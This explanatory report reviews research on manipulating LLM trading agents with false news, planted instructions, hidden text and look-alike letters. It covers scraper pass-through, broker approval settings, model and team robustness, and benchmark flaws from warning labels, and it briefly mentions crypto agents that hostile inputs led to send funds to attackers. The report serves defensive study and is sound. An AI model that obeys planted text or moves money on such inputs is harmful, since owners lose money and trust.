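The last attack almost always changed the decision, but the change usually left the account's position the same because of how the account trades. It cannot sell short, and it invests everything on the first "buy" and ignores further purchases until it has sold.

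The averages per attempt count failed attacks as zero, so they understate what a successful one costs. For planted instructions, dividing by the success rate gives a loss of roughly $110 per changed decision, or about 0.1% of the account. The same division turns the false articles' $4 into a gain of about $20. (Both figures are approximate, because the table averages attacks aimed at buying and attacks aimed at selling.)

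These losses are far smaller than the 3.67 points in the sentiment pipeline, and much of the difference comes from the methods. Na and colleagues fixed every later decision, so one error could affect the account only until the original decisions brought its position back into line. Rizvani and colleagues let the whole system keep running, so their result includes any real knock-on losses but also the chance effects of a slightly different cash balance. The true cost of one bad headline in a comparable account is probably between the two.

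Na and colleagues also tested an attack that continues every day. They ran full sequences of decisions through their simplified teams of three analysts, with 10% of one analyst's items poisoned to encourage buying. The table gives the return minus that of buying and holding the asset, in percentage points, averaged over the five assets.

| How the team reaches a decision | No attack | False articles | Planted instructions |
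|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Analysts revise their reports, then one agent decides | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| One agent decides from all the reports | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Analysts report in sequence | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

Every attacked team did worse than its clean version. The voting team did about 12 points worse, or $12,000 on each $100,000 account, but much of that gap reflects how little the clean team traded. In 305 clean decisions, it bought 11 times and sold once, so its accounts probably spent most of the quarter in cash. An account in cash beats buy-and-hold whenever the asset falls. Once the attack made the team buy, its accounts behaved much like buy-and-hold accounts and lost that advantage.

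On this reading, the attack put the owner's money into a falling market. The same forced purchases would have made money in a rising quarter, and the attack would have appeared profitable in the results.

### Victims who end up richer

Wang and Saxena ran a single agent through two months of real prices on six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and another $10,000 it could borrow. One false news item made little difference. The agent finished $30 better off on average after a false piece of good news and $125 better off after a false piece of bad news, amounts that ordinary price movements could easily produce.

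Then they repeated the false item throughout the period. The positive item was the staged agreement among several sources, and the negative item was the chief executive's arrest. The table shows how each account's final value and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a high point to a later low) differed from those in the clean run.

| Stock | Good news: final value | Good news: drawdown | Bad news: final value | Bad news: drawdown |
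|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 | $0 | 0.0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 | −$783 | −4.5 |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 | +$353 | −5.6 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 | −$799 | −8.1 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 | −$670 | −4.7 |
| **Mean** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9** | **−$309** | **−4.1** |

Micron accounts for most of the $1,309 average gain from false good news. Without it, the average is $590. Neither six stocks over one two-month window nor *TradeTrap*'s one-month runs can show whether such attacks usually make or lose money for their victims. Both do show that the final value depends on which way the market happened to move after the attacker chose the position.

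The drawdowns are a better guide to the harm. Good news made the agent buy with borrowed money, and if an account with $10,000 of its own money holds $16,000 of stock, a 10% fall in the stock loses 16% of that money. The Microsoft account finished $503 ahead of its clean run, but its largest fall was 16.7 points deeper. Its owner might well have closed the account at the bottom, which the backtest doesn't allow for. False bad news kept accounts out of the market, so they earned less but also had smaller falls.

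An owner who looks only at profit could therefore conclude that nothing was wrong, or even that the agent was doing well. The owner would learn more by comparing the agent's positions with the ones its policy called for.

### What an attacker would need to make money

Wang and Saxena estimate that generating a false news item costs less than a cent, with no extra cost for each additional victim. Each piece of false good news made their agent place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, about 80% of the $20,000 it could spend.

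But the $16,000 would not recur every day, because an agent that has just spent 80% of its buying power can't spend that much again the next day unless it sells. False bad news can make the agent sell only stock it already owns, and on most days in these tests it owned none.

None of this money goes to the attacker either. To profit, the attacker must own the stock before the agents buy it and sell it afterwards at a higher price, or short it before the agents sell. Both require capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena count any changed decision as a success on the grounds that an attacker could trade ahead of it, but the attacker they define has no capital or brokerage account.

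Even an attacker with money needs the agents' orders to move the price. Wang and Saxena estimate this with Kyle's lambda ($\lambda$), a standard measure of how far the price moves for each unit of net buying or selling. For a thinly traded stock they assume a value of about $10^{-7}$ and conclude that one agent's order costs the agent $5 to $20 in worse prices. They don't state the units clearly, and the result depends on them. It works if $\lambda$ is the proportional change in price per dollar traded:

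$$10^{-7} \times 16{,}000 = 0.0016 = 0.16\%$$

If the price rises steadily as the order fills, the agent pays half of that rise on average, or $0.5 \times 0.0016 \times 16{,}000 \approx \$12.80$, which is within Wang and Saxena's range of $5 to $20. Kyle's lambda more often means dollars of price change per share traded. Under that definition, buying 160 shares of a $100 stock would raise its price by about two thousandths of a cent, and the whole order would cost the agent less than one cent. The estimate therefore holds only under the first definition, and even then $10^{-7}$ is assumed rather than measured. Wang and Saxena treat their range as an upper limit for the six stocks in their backtest, which are larger and easier to trade.

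The same assumption gives a rough ceiling on the attacker's profit. If the attacker already holds stock worth $K$ and the agents then buy $F$ dollars' worth, the holding gains about

$$\text{gain} \approx \lambda F K$$

With one agent, $F$ is $16,000. An attacker who holds $50,000 of the stock would gain about $80 before fees, but only if the price stayed up long enough to sell. An attacker with no capital would gain nothing, however many agents believe the story. Wang and Saxena estimate the possible profit at about $10 per agent, but they count the agents' trading costs as the attacker's income. Most of that money would go to whoever sold to the agents.

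An outsider has little financial reason to attack a single victim. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants the victim to lose money, like the attacker in Rizvani and colleagues' study, though that person can't know in advance on which days it will cause losses.

### Could many agents move a market?

The financial case for the attack depends on affecting many agents. Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents read the same public feeds through a few similar models, so one post could push them all into the same trade at once. This is a hypothesis, and none of the three studies could have detected such an effect, because they all replayed historical prices, which simulated orders can't change.

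Suppose 1,000 copies of the agent each buy $16,000 of the same stock, for a total of $16 million. For the thinly traded stock in the previous estimate, the formula predicts a price rise of 160%. This isn't a serious forecast, because the formula assumes that each extra dollar has the same effect, which stops being true long before that point. But it does suggest that so much sudden buying would badly disrupt a small stock. Multiplying one agent's trading cost by 1,000 gives about $10,000, which is too low because it treats each agent as if it traded alone. Wang and Saxena note that the effect grows faster than the number of agents when their orders arrive within a few seconds of each other.

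The same orders would matter much less for a large company's stock. If one of the biggest American stocks trades roughly $5 billion a day, the agents' $16 million is 0.32% of that, or about 75 seconds of average trading. The market would probably absorb the orders without much trouble if they arrived over half an hour. To reach 10% of the day's trading, the attacker would need orders from 31,250 agents. At the 61.7% success rate for false news in the main test, about 50,000 agents would have to read the story.

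A stock that trades only $20 million a day would be far easier to move, since $16 million is 80% of that. But 1,000 agents would have to be watching it that day with money to spend, and false news about one company rarely made the agent trade another company's stock. The stocks that attract the most agents are presumably also the hardest to move.

The agents would also have to collect the post at nearly the same time, trade without a person's approval, and react in the same way. Wang and Saxena point out that the same false items changed the decisions of models from three companies, which suggests a common reaction is possible. But even their one agent reacted differently depending on its trading mode and what it had planned to do. Agents with no position can at most cancel purchases, so a false story of disaster could cause selling only by agents that already own the stock.

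Other traders would also have to leave the inflated price alone. Anyone who knew the story was false could sell to the agents and push the price back down. But some traders might make the movement larger. Wang and Saxena describe trend-following programs that buy during a sudden rise, and falls that trigger stop-loss orders and cause more selling. Their own agent sets stop-loss prices, and its conservative mode calls for very tight ones. A first wave of selling could therefore trigger sales by cautious agents that had never read the false story.

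The strongest precedent is the fake Associated Press tweet of 2013. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 then lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The tweet came from a trusted account and reported explosions at the White House, so almost every trader had a reason to sell. The episode doesn't show how many automated readers it takes to move a market, and Wang and Saxena decline to estimate the number from it. A simulated market in which the agents' own orders move the price would be a better test, but Wang and Saxena leave that to future work.

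## Could a manipulated headline reach a live account?

False news could reach a live account. At least two large American brokers now let AI agents place real orders without a person approving each one, and one of them suggests that customers have their agents read the news. Invisible edits would be less likely to reach an account, because they work only if nothing cleans the text on the way. No known experiment has followed a manipulated headline from publication to a real trade, so the evidence covers each step separately.

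### What scraping software lets through

Rizvani and colleagues examined four programming libraries that extract text from web pages and three tools for building or testing trading systems to see whether this software would pass on invisible edits. The results apply to default settings in mid-2025.

| Software | Purpose | Hidden text | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapy | Collecting web pages | Kept | Kept |
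| BeautifulSoup | Reading page code | Kept | Kept |
| Cheerio | Reading page code | Kept | Kept |
| newspaper3k | Extracting articles | Partly removed | Kept |
| QuantConnect | Building trading systems | No filter | No filter |
| OpenBB | Supplying financial data | No filter | No filter |
| Backtrader | Running backtests | No filter | No filter |

Only newspaper3k removed hidden text. The paper's main text says that it strips this text, but the appendix says that it removes only some of it.

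The researchers also point out that none of the four libraries normalises Unicode, which means converting different encodings of the same character into one standard form. Standard normalisation would not stop the attack, though, because it treats the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as different letters. Undoing the substitution takes a list of look-alikes, such as the one in the researchers' own cleaning program.

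The results for the trading tools are weaker evidence than those for the libraries because they come from finding no filter in a platform, rather than from watching a manipulated headline pass through it. QuantConnect's default news comes from an outside provider, Tiingo, which might clean the text first. Backtrader passes the strategy whatever headlines the user has loaded, so any protection would have to be in the user's code.

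Rizvani and colleagues nevertheless consider all three libraries vulnerable, and they notified the maintainers in September 2025. They report no reply, and the defaults may have changed since. They think the mistake is feeding the output to a trading model as if the source were trustworthy, and they don't blame the libraries, which are designed to return a page's code unchanged.

Even a perfect text cleaner would leave false news unchanged. Whether false news gets past this stage depends on which sources the system reads.

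### Where professionals get their news

In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues put that question in a questionnaire to 83 industry practitioners found through LinkedIn and other public sources, and 27 (32%) answered. Of the 27, twelve worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds, and about half were quantitative researchers.

Sixteen of them (59%) said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models. Ten named an in-house team, eight said that several parties share the work, and three named a trading platform or broker. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

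Rizvani and colleagues reasonably take this as support for their choice of Refinitiv headlines, but it also weakens the case that invisible edits threaten professional firms. The library tests concern text scraped from the web, while most of these respondents use vendors, and the researchers consider tampering inside a vendor very unlikely. An edit made at the original publisher could still reach a vendor's customers, but only if it survived the vendor's processing. The researchers don't know whether vendors remove such edits, and they recommend that vendors disclose whether they do.

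The survey's other answers are harder to interpret. Nineteen people said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading is at least somewhat common in their industry. When asked how they use AI themselves or plan to use it, only nine chose scoring news sentiment, while 13 chose summarising research. Nine also chose classifying headlines and nine chose generating trading signals, but these may or may not be the same people.

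Twenty-four respondents said it was somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into making a wrong trade. The question didn't mention invisible edits, so they may have been thinking only of false news.

We can't infer from this sample how common any of this is across the industry. The researchers chose whom to invite, and people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Even if the sample of 27 had been random, the true share relying on vendors could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Rizvani and colleagues avoid general claims for this reason.

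### What Robinhood's agents may do

Amateur investors are a different case, because their agents may read the open web and brokers have recently made it easy to connect those agents to real money. In May 2026, Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began letting users link outside agents such as Claude to a separate trading account. The link uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model operate other software.

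That version required some technical skill, but the agent Robinhood added to its own app in late September does not, Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English.

Some of the suggested uses depend on text that an outsider can plant. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* proposes asking an agent to weigh "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" for and against a stock. In another sample request, the agent reads news and industry reports and builds a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Little-known stocks often trade thinly, which makes their prices easier to move.

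Robinhood might not see the headline in such a case. An early list of its tools for outside agents, published in *Trading with your agent*, covers prices, positions and orders but not news. An agent would presumably have to get news through its own web search or another service. Robinhood would then receive a routine order for an ordinary stock, with nothing to show that a false story had prompted it. The library tests didn't cover the search tools built into chatbots, so they don't show how those tools would handle a manipulated headline.

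Whether a person must approve each order depends on the version and the settings, and the sources conflict. Robinhood's product page for the new agents, *Put institutional power to work*, says customers review each trade before the agent places it, "with approvals turned on by default". Roberts says users can opt for approval. The comparison site Finder says trade approvals are still rolling out. These sources may describe different weeks or different products, because the outside agents and the in-app agent have separate histories.

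Robinhood lets an agent trade alone if its owner allows it. In its overview for outside agents, the company warns that an agent told to act without asking "can place trades without your confirmation". When the product launched, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". For purchases on its credit card, it let customers require their approval for every payment.

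The safety of an approval step also depends on what enforces it. If the owner has only asked the agent to seek approval first, the language model has to remember and obey that request, and a planted instruction is meant to influence that same model. A switch in the broker's software would be safer, provided the software itself refuses unapproved orders.

The most detailed description of such a switch is in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing an unreleased version. The agent presents each trade for confirmation when the switch is on. With it off, scheduled tasks could run as often as once a minute and keep trading until the owner stopped them. Stopping them would not cancel orders already sent. The public product may work differently. Its page lists continuous and scheduled trading, which Robinhood calls "Loops", as coming soon.

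Other limits reduce the damage from a mistaken trade but don't prevent it. The agent can trade only in its own account, although it can read the details of the customer's other accounts, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* adds that the customer gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The notification may help the customer reverse a bad trade, but it comes too late to stop it.

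### Interactive Brokers and Public

Interactive Brokers, which offers more markets, started with a stricter rule and relaxed it within five months. In June 2026, it let customers connect Claude to their accounts, but every order still needed manual approval, Chmiel (2026) reports in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. He contrasts this with rivals that were testing fully autonomous agents.

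On 21 October 2026, Interactive Brokers announced "Autonomous Trading", which lets eligible customers' AI systems submit orders without the customer approving each one. The customer moves money into a separate part of the account, called an AI Partition, and describes in ordinary language what the AI should do. The AI can monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds around the world. The older service continues, and its customers still review and submit every order, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*.

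Most of the announcement's examples are rules about numbers, such as cutting any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8%. False news has little effect on such rules, because the AI only has to read the account to follow them. Instructions expose an account when they leave the AI to judge what a piece of news means, and the announcement also says that connected AI can "monitor market developments" and act on them.

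Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets two conditions for autonomous trading. The customer must have an individual account without margin (money borrowed from the broker) and must have made at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode that requires approval.

The first condition rules out buying with borrowed money, which deepened drawdowns in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and it generally rules out short sales too. The second condition shows that the customer knows how to use the system, but ten approved trades give almost no evidence of how the AI would react to a false report, unless one appeared during those two weeks.

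Public, another American broker, also lets customers connect their own agents through MCP, as do the trading platform eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Roberts. He expects them to offer built-in agents soon.

### How many accounts are exposed?

Roberts reports, using Robinhood's figures, that more than 150,000 of its customers had opened accounts for outside agents by late September 2026. That is about 0.5% of its customers. He also writes that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 times per account. That figure probably includes requests for prices and balances, because 200 trades a day would be extraordinary for the average amateur's agent.

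By the earlier estimates, it would take 50,000 readers to make a real difference to one of the largest American stocks. That is a third of all these accounts, and each would have to read the same story on the same day and have thousands of dollars to spend. This doesn't look like a realistic threat to the largest stocks yet, but a small stock would need far fewer agents, and the new in-app agent could increase the number of accounts quickly.

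Regardless of these totals, an individual account is exposed if its agent reads public text, can choose what to buy and can trade without approval. Nobody has published how many accounts meet all three conditions.

### What would an approval step catch?

Requiring approval lets a person stop a wrong order, but its usefulness depends on the attack. Suppose hidden text makes an agent read good news about Halden Tools as bad, and the agent proposes to sell. An owner who opens the article will see only the good news and may well refuse the trade. But if the approval screen shows just "sell 50 shares of Halden Tools", the owner has no particular reason to open it.

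False news is harder to catch with an approval step, because the owner can believe it too. An owner who reads a false report that the chief executive of Halden Tools has been arrested might quickly approve the sale the agent proposes. The approval step helps only if the owner first checks the story against another source.

Owner approval also can't catch a trade that the agent fails to propose. This can happen if look-alike letters hide good news from the agent, or if false bad news leads it to cancel a planned purchase. To catch these errors, the owner would need the agent to report the trades it considered and rejected, with its reasons.

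### False reports in real markets

Two well-known incidents show that false reports can reach real orders very quickly, though neither reveals what language models contributed.

A fake Associated Press tweet reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama shortly after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by roughly 1% within a few minutes and recovered about as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story. Some programs already traded on alarming words in headlines, but today's large language models did not exist, so the incident is evidence about fast traders in general, both human and automated.

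The second incident was closer to the kind of distortion that *AutoRedTrader* produces. On 7 April 2025, with markets falling over President Trump's new tariffs, posts on X claimed that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had been asked about a pause in a television interview that morning, but he had not said this. The business channel CNBC repeated the claim on air, and Reuters then carried it. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% early in the day, was briefly up more than 3%. It fell back after the White House called the report fake news.

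This incident also shows that reputable news suppliers can carry false news. A claim that began on social media reached professional news services within minutes, without anyone breaking into a vendor's systems. An agent restricted to trusted outlets could still have read it.

The effect on an agent would have depended on when it read the news. One that checked every minute could have bought near the top, while one that ran once each morning would probably have missed the whole episode or read the denial along with the claim. Two days later, Trump actually announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and shares rose so much that an agent that had bought the index at the peak of the false rally and held it would have been ahead by that day's close.

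Language models were widely available by April 2025, and some trading systems certainly used them. But human traders and older programs received the same headline, and an index reflects everyone's orders. Isolating the models' effect on the index would require records from individual accounts showing the text each system processed, the decision it produced and the time its order arrived.

### Crypto agents that lost real money

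Some autonomous agents have lost real money, mostly in cryptocurrency. Na and colleagues cite six-figure losses by deployed agents as a reason to take their experiments seriously. Those losses had two causes, and neither was a false headline that led to a bad trade.

In one case, the agent took a harmful action that no safeguard stopped, apparently because of a mistake rather than an attack. In the others, "adversarial inputs" led an agent to transfer funds to an attacker. That phrase could cover text the agent found online as well as direct messages to it.

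Getting a trading system to transfer funds to the attacker is a different and more profitable crime than planting false news. The attacker doesn't need to own any stock or wait for the price to move, and a cryptocurrency payment is usually irreversible.

The transfer attack also needs an agent that can send money to strangers. The tools Robinhood listed for outside agents in the early version could place and cancel share orders but could not move money out of the account. An attacker who deceived such an agent could make it trade badly but would have difficulty stealing money that way. The crypto losses therefore show that hostile text can control an agent with real money, but they give little indication of how often a false headline would change a stock order.

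### Law and supervision

Spreading false news to move a share price is already illegal in the United States and the European Union. The American rule most often applied is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits spreading information, including over the internet, that gives false or misleading signals about a security, if the person spreading it knew or should have known that it was false.

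Both rules easily cover a headline that invents an arrest or takeover, whether a person or a program reads it. Swapping in look-alike letters is a less obvious case, because the visible headline remains true. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on broader bans on deceptive schemes. The law also deters only people the authorities can find, and an attacker who has an anonymous account and never trades may be hard to trace.

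Brokers must also check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's market access rule requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like errors in price or size. EU law places similar duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm. These controls are designed to catch runaway programs and typing mistakes. An order for 50 shares at the current price, from an account with enough cash, passes all of them even if a fabricated story prompted it.

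The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, treats AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 report, according to The Decoder. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval, exceed what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to trace. FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where a person needs to be involved. Tracking would be especially useful against false news if the records included the articles an agent had read, because a reviewer can't tell from its orders alone whether it was deceived or made a bad guess.

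Robinhood's launch prompted lawmakers to ask the SEC in July 2026 whether agentic trading is safe and what it means for investor protection, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

For now, the brokers' terms make customers bear the losses. Robinhood tells users that they are responsible for every trade their agent places, including those it makes without asking. Roberts writes that the company doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it likens acting on an agent's suggestions to acting on something heard from a friend or found on the internet. He considers it unclear who would be legally liable if an agent's trades went wrong.

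## Do stronger models or teams of models resist?

Stronger models resist some attacks better, but no model tested resisted all of them, and newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. Some teams of models did much better in simulation. The best team changed its decision in 9% of attacked runs, compared with 75% for a single agent. A team that debated the same false news did no better than the single agent. Readers should treat low rates like 9% with some caution, because a system that rarely trades looks robust even if it treats every false story as true.

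### Invisible edits on ten models

Rizvani and colleagues rebuilt the sentiment pipelines with other language models, and the results also show how well each model handles the two invisible edits. The tables cover ten models including FinBERT, although the number in the paper's abstract is nine. Three of the ten are specialised in finance and seven are general-purpose.

| Model | Headlines matched to the right company, clean | Matched, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text | Average change in sentiment score |
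|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% | −0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% | −0.10 |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% | −1.01 |
| 4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% | −0.04 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% | −0.99 |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% | +0.02 |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% | −0.31 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% | −0.52 |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% | −0.45 |
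| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% | −1.03 |

O3 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Rizvani and colleagues think it recognised the Cyrillic letters and corrected them. That can't be the whole explanation, because O3 Pro, which spends more computing time on each answer, lost nearly six times as many matches. GPT-5 came out later than both and lost almost half of its matches. The model listed as 4o-mini-high, probably a typo for o4-mini-high, another reasoning model, did worse still.

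The models rank quite differently on hidden text. O3 Pro did worst, while 4o-mini, which missed most company names written with look-alike letters, was among the best four. Choosing a model because it resists one invisible edit may therefore give no protection against the other.

The reversal rates for GPT-5, 4o and 4o-mini are probably too high, though. They count changes in both directions, from good news to bad and from bad to good. Suppose every headline scores either 1 or −1, a share $a$ goes from good to bad, and a share $b$ goes from bad to good. For GPT-5, that gives:

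$$a + b = 0.43, \qquad 2(b - a) = -0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 0.24,\ b = 0.19$$

The hidden phrase about losses and job cuts would then have made 19% of the headlines look better, which is implausible. More likely, these models sometimes give the same headline different scores on different runs. The researchers fixed the random seeds only for the models they ran themselves and report no second clean run for the others. O3's figures don't have this problem, since a 40% reversal rate and an average change of −0.90 fit reversals that almost always went from good to bad. O3 also became more confident under attack, so an owner who watched for uncertain answers would have missed its errors.

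The trading results for hidden text are hard to trust. O3 and 4o-mini-high had almost the same average change in sentiment, yet the attack reportedly affected 9.1% of days for O3 and 61.0% for 4o-mini-high. For all nine alternatives to FinBERT, the share of days affected by hidden text is also within three percentage points of the share affected by look-alike letters. Hidden text leaves company names intact, so the close match has no obvious explanation. The scores in the table are better evidence of how each model handles the edit.

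On clean news, O3 earned 16.8% and the less robust FinLLaMA earned 19.5%. Rizvani and colleagues warn that robustness may therefore reduce profit, but O3 earned more than any of the other six general-purpose models. The gap between O3 and FinLLaMA is also small, since one changed trade could alter an account's final return by far more.

### False news on larger models

Wang and Saxena retested five of their most effective false texts on GPT-4o, the larger version of the model in their main test, and on GPT-5. Each model did 75 runs, reading every text three times for each of five stocks.

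| Kind of false news | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single invented fact (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague sentiment | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator readings | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Staged agreement | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All five texts** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 have almost the same average, but they failed on different material. GPT-4o acted on nearly every invented fact and ignored all the fake indicators. GPT-5 did better on invented facts and worse on everything else. Their averages are this close because two of the five texts were invented facts. If each kind of false news counted equally, the averages would be 57% for GPT-4o-mini, 32% for GPT-4o and 46% for GPT-5, and GPT-4o would clearly resist better than GPT-5, despite being the older model.

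The samples are small. Except for the figures on invented facts, each figure comes from three runs on each of five stocks, so GPT-5's 60% on fake indicators could come from just three stocks, and GPT-4o-mini's 20% from one.

GPT-5 may have done better on invented facts because it kept better track of its holdings, not because it doubted the facts. Both texts were bad news about a company's executives, and a sensible trader who believed the arrest story would still do nothing about a stock he didn't own. GPT-5 never changed its decision on Apple or Microsoft, where it had no position, but it did so in about 13 of 18 runs on the other three stocks, which Wang and Saxena describe it as already owning. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision on all five stocks, even though it often had nothing to sell.

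### What a model can check

Wang and Saxena attribute GPT-4o's results to the contents of its prompt, which includes genuine indicators such as the relative strength index (RSI), a number from 0 to 100 that shows how strongly a price has recently risen or fallen. Suppose the real RSI for Halden Tools is 55 and a false news item gives it as 20. The prompt contains both numbers, so a capable model can notice the conflict and rely on the genuine data.

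An invented arrest is different because the prices and indicators were recorded before the supposed arrest, so they look the same whether or not it happened. However well the model reasons, it can't tell from the prompt whether the arrest is real. It would need another source, such as a company statement or a report from an independent outlet.

A model can still use general knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible. A ruling on a new drug makes no sense for an oil company, so a model could reject that claim without looking anything up, although GPT-4o-mini often didn't. General knowledge doesn't help a model detect a plausible lie about an executive.

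This account is logically sound, but the results fit it only partly. GPT-5 received the same genuine indicators as GPT-4o and still acted on the fake ones in 60% of runs, so a model that can check a claim evidently won't always do so. The staged agreement doesn't fit well either. The example that Wang and Saxena print consists of rumours from unnamed commentators, which the price data could hardly contradict. GPT-4o may have ignored it because the sources were vague.

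Most of their tests used cheap, fast models. They argue that a reasoning model takes seconds or minutes longer, by which time the news has lost its trading value, and costs ten to a hundred times as much per decision. This is a fair argument for agents that trade within seconds. But in their backtest, orders wait for the next market opening, so another minute of reasoning wouldn't delay the trade. Someone whose agent trades once a day could well afford a stronger model.

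### The effect of a warning label

The tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5 also used the marker that labelled the false item adversarial. Wang and Saxena compared marked and unmarked stories on three models besides GPT-4o-mini, using the same 12 stories. The marked story came after the other news, while the unmarked one was the top headline. Each rate comes from 108 runs on three stocks.

| Model | Marked as adversarial | Ordinary headline |
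|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

This is a serious problem for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. On the marked version, Claude looks immune and leads the next-best model by 34 points. On the unmarked version, it is still the best of the four, but its lead is only 14 points, and nearly half of the runs ended in a different trade. An owner who chose Claude based on the marked version would badly underestimate the risk.

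The label had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini but a decisive effect on Claude, so it distorts the models' ranking as well as their scores. A benchmark's designers couldn't correct this by adding a few points to every score. A labeled test largely measures whether a model heeds a warning, which an attacker won't supply. The error is largest for a cautious model, which an owner worried about false news would be most likely to choose.

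The two versions differ in position as well as labelling, so the marker may not account for the whole gap. Testing marked and unmarked stories in both positions would separate the two effects. Some of Claude's 46% could also be a reaction to any prominent news, which could be tested by putting a genuine headline at the top of the feed. Since the researchers chose stories that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini, the rates may not apply to false news in general.

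GPT-4o and GPT-5 might also do worse without the marker, but nobody has published that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are the newest models in these tests. Neither Wang and Saxena nor Rizvani and colleagues tested any model released since mid-2026, so we can't tell from their results how the latest models would respond.

### A chain, a star and a debate

Even if a single model can't verify a story, a team of models might flag it as doubtful. Wang and Saxena built three teams, each ending with a trader model that followed the same trading policy as their single agent.

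In the linear chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the star pipeline, separate analysts cover company fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment. They report to an aggregator, which passes one summary to the trader. In the peer debate, three analysts write their own assessments and exchange views over two rounds, and the trader then acts on the full record.

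The researchers attacked each team with one text of each kind, five times on each of eight stocks, for 200 runs per team. They reran the single agent under the same conditions.

| Kind of false news | Single agent | Linear chain | Star pipeline | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single invented fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
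| Fake indicator readings | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Staged agreement | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Mean** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the star's result to cross-checking. The aggregator compares the false claim with the other analysts' reports and the real indicators, then gives the trader a cautious summary instead of the original item. The chain has a review step but no parallel reports to check against, which may be why staged agreement still worked on it about half the time. In the debate, the analysts repeat the story to one another until they seem to agree, and the trader acts on that.

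Distinctive words from the false story appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run of all three teams, so the star didn't remove the story. The teams differed in what the trader did with the version it received.

That suggests the star may also protect the trader by making the story less vivid, even if the aggregator never classified it as false. In the earlier wording test, the arrest story worked only when it cited an authority and sounded urgent. A summary could easily drop those features, whereas a full debate record might keep them. The researchers could test this explanation by giving the star's trader the original text along with the summary.

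### Scoring a team against itself

The percentages in that table compare each team's decision under attack with the single agent's decision on clean data. This is a poor standard for a team that would have decided differently from the single agent on clean data. Suppose the single agent would hold Halden Tools, the debate team would buy it, and a false story makes the team hold. The attack has stopped a purchase, but the score shows no change because the team now matches the single agent.

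Wang and Saxena therefore rescored all the runs against each team's own clean decisions. The debate team's score rose from 74.5% to 83.5%, the chain's from 28.5% to 31.0%, and the star's from 9.0% to 9.5%. By this fairer measure, the debate team changed its decisions more often than the single agent did.

The rescoring also shows that the star traded as often as the single agent on clean data, so its low rate doesn't come from being more passive overall. But both planned a trade on only one of the eight stocks, so the test mainly shows that false news rarely provoked the star into a new trade. It provides very little evidence about whether the star would keep to a trade it had already planned.

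The little evidence there is looks worrying. The invented fact changed the star's decision in 5 of 40 runs (12%), which is what we would see if it changed the decision on one stock every time and never on the others. If that stock was the planned purchase, the star failed every time in the one case where bad news could have cancelled a trade. The paper doesn't break these results down by stock, so this is only a possibility.

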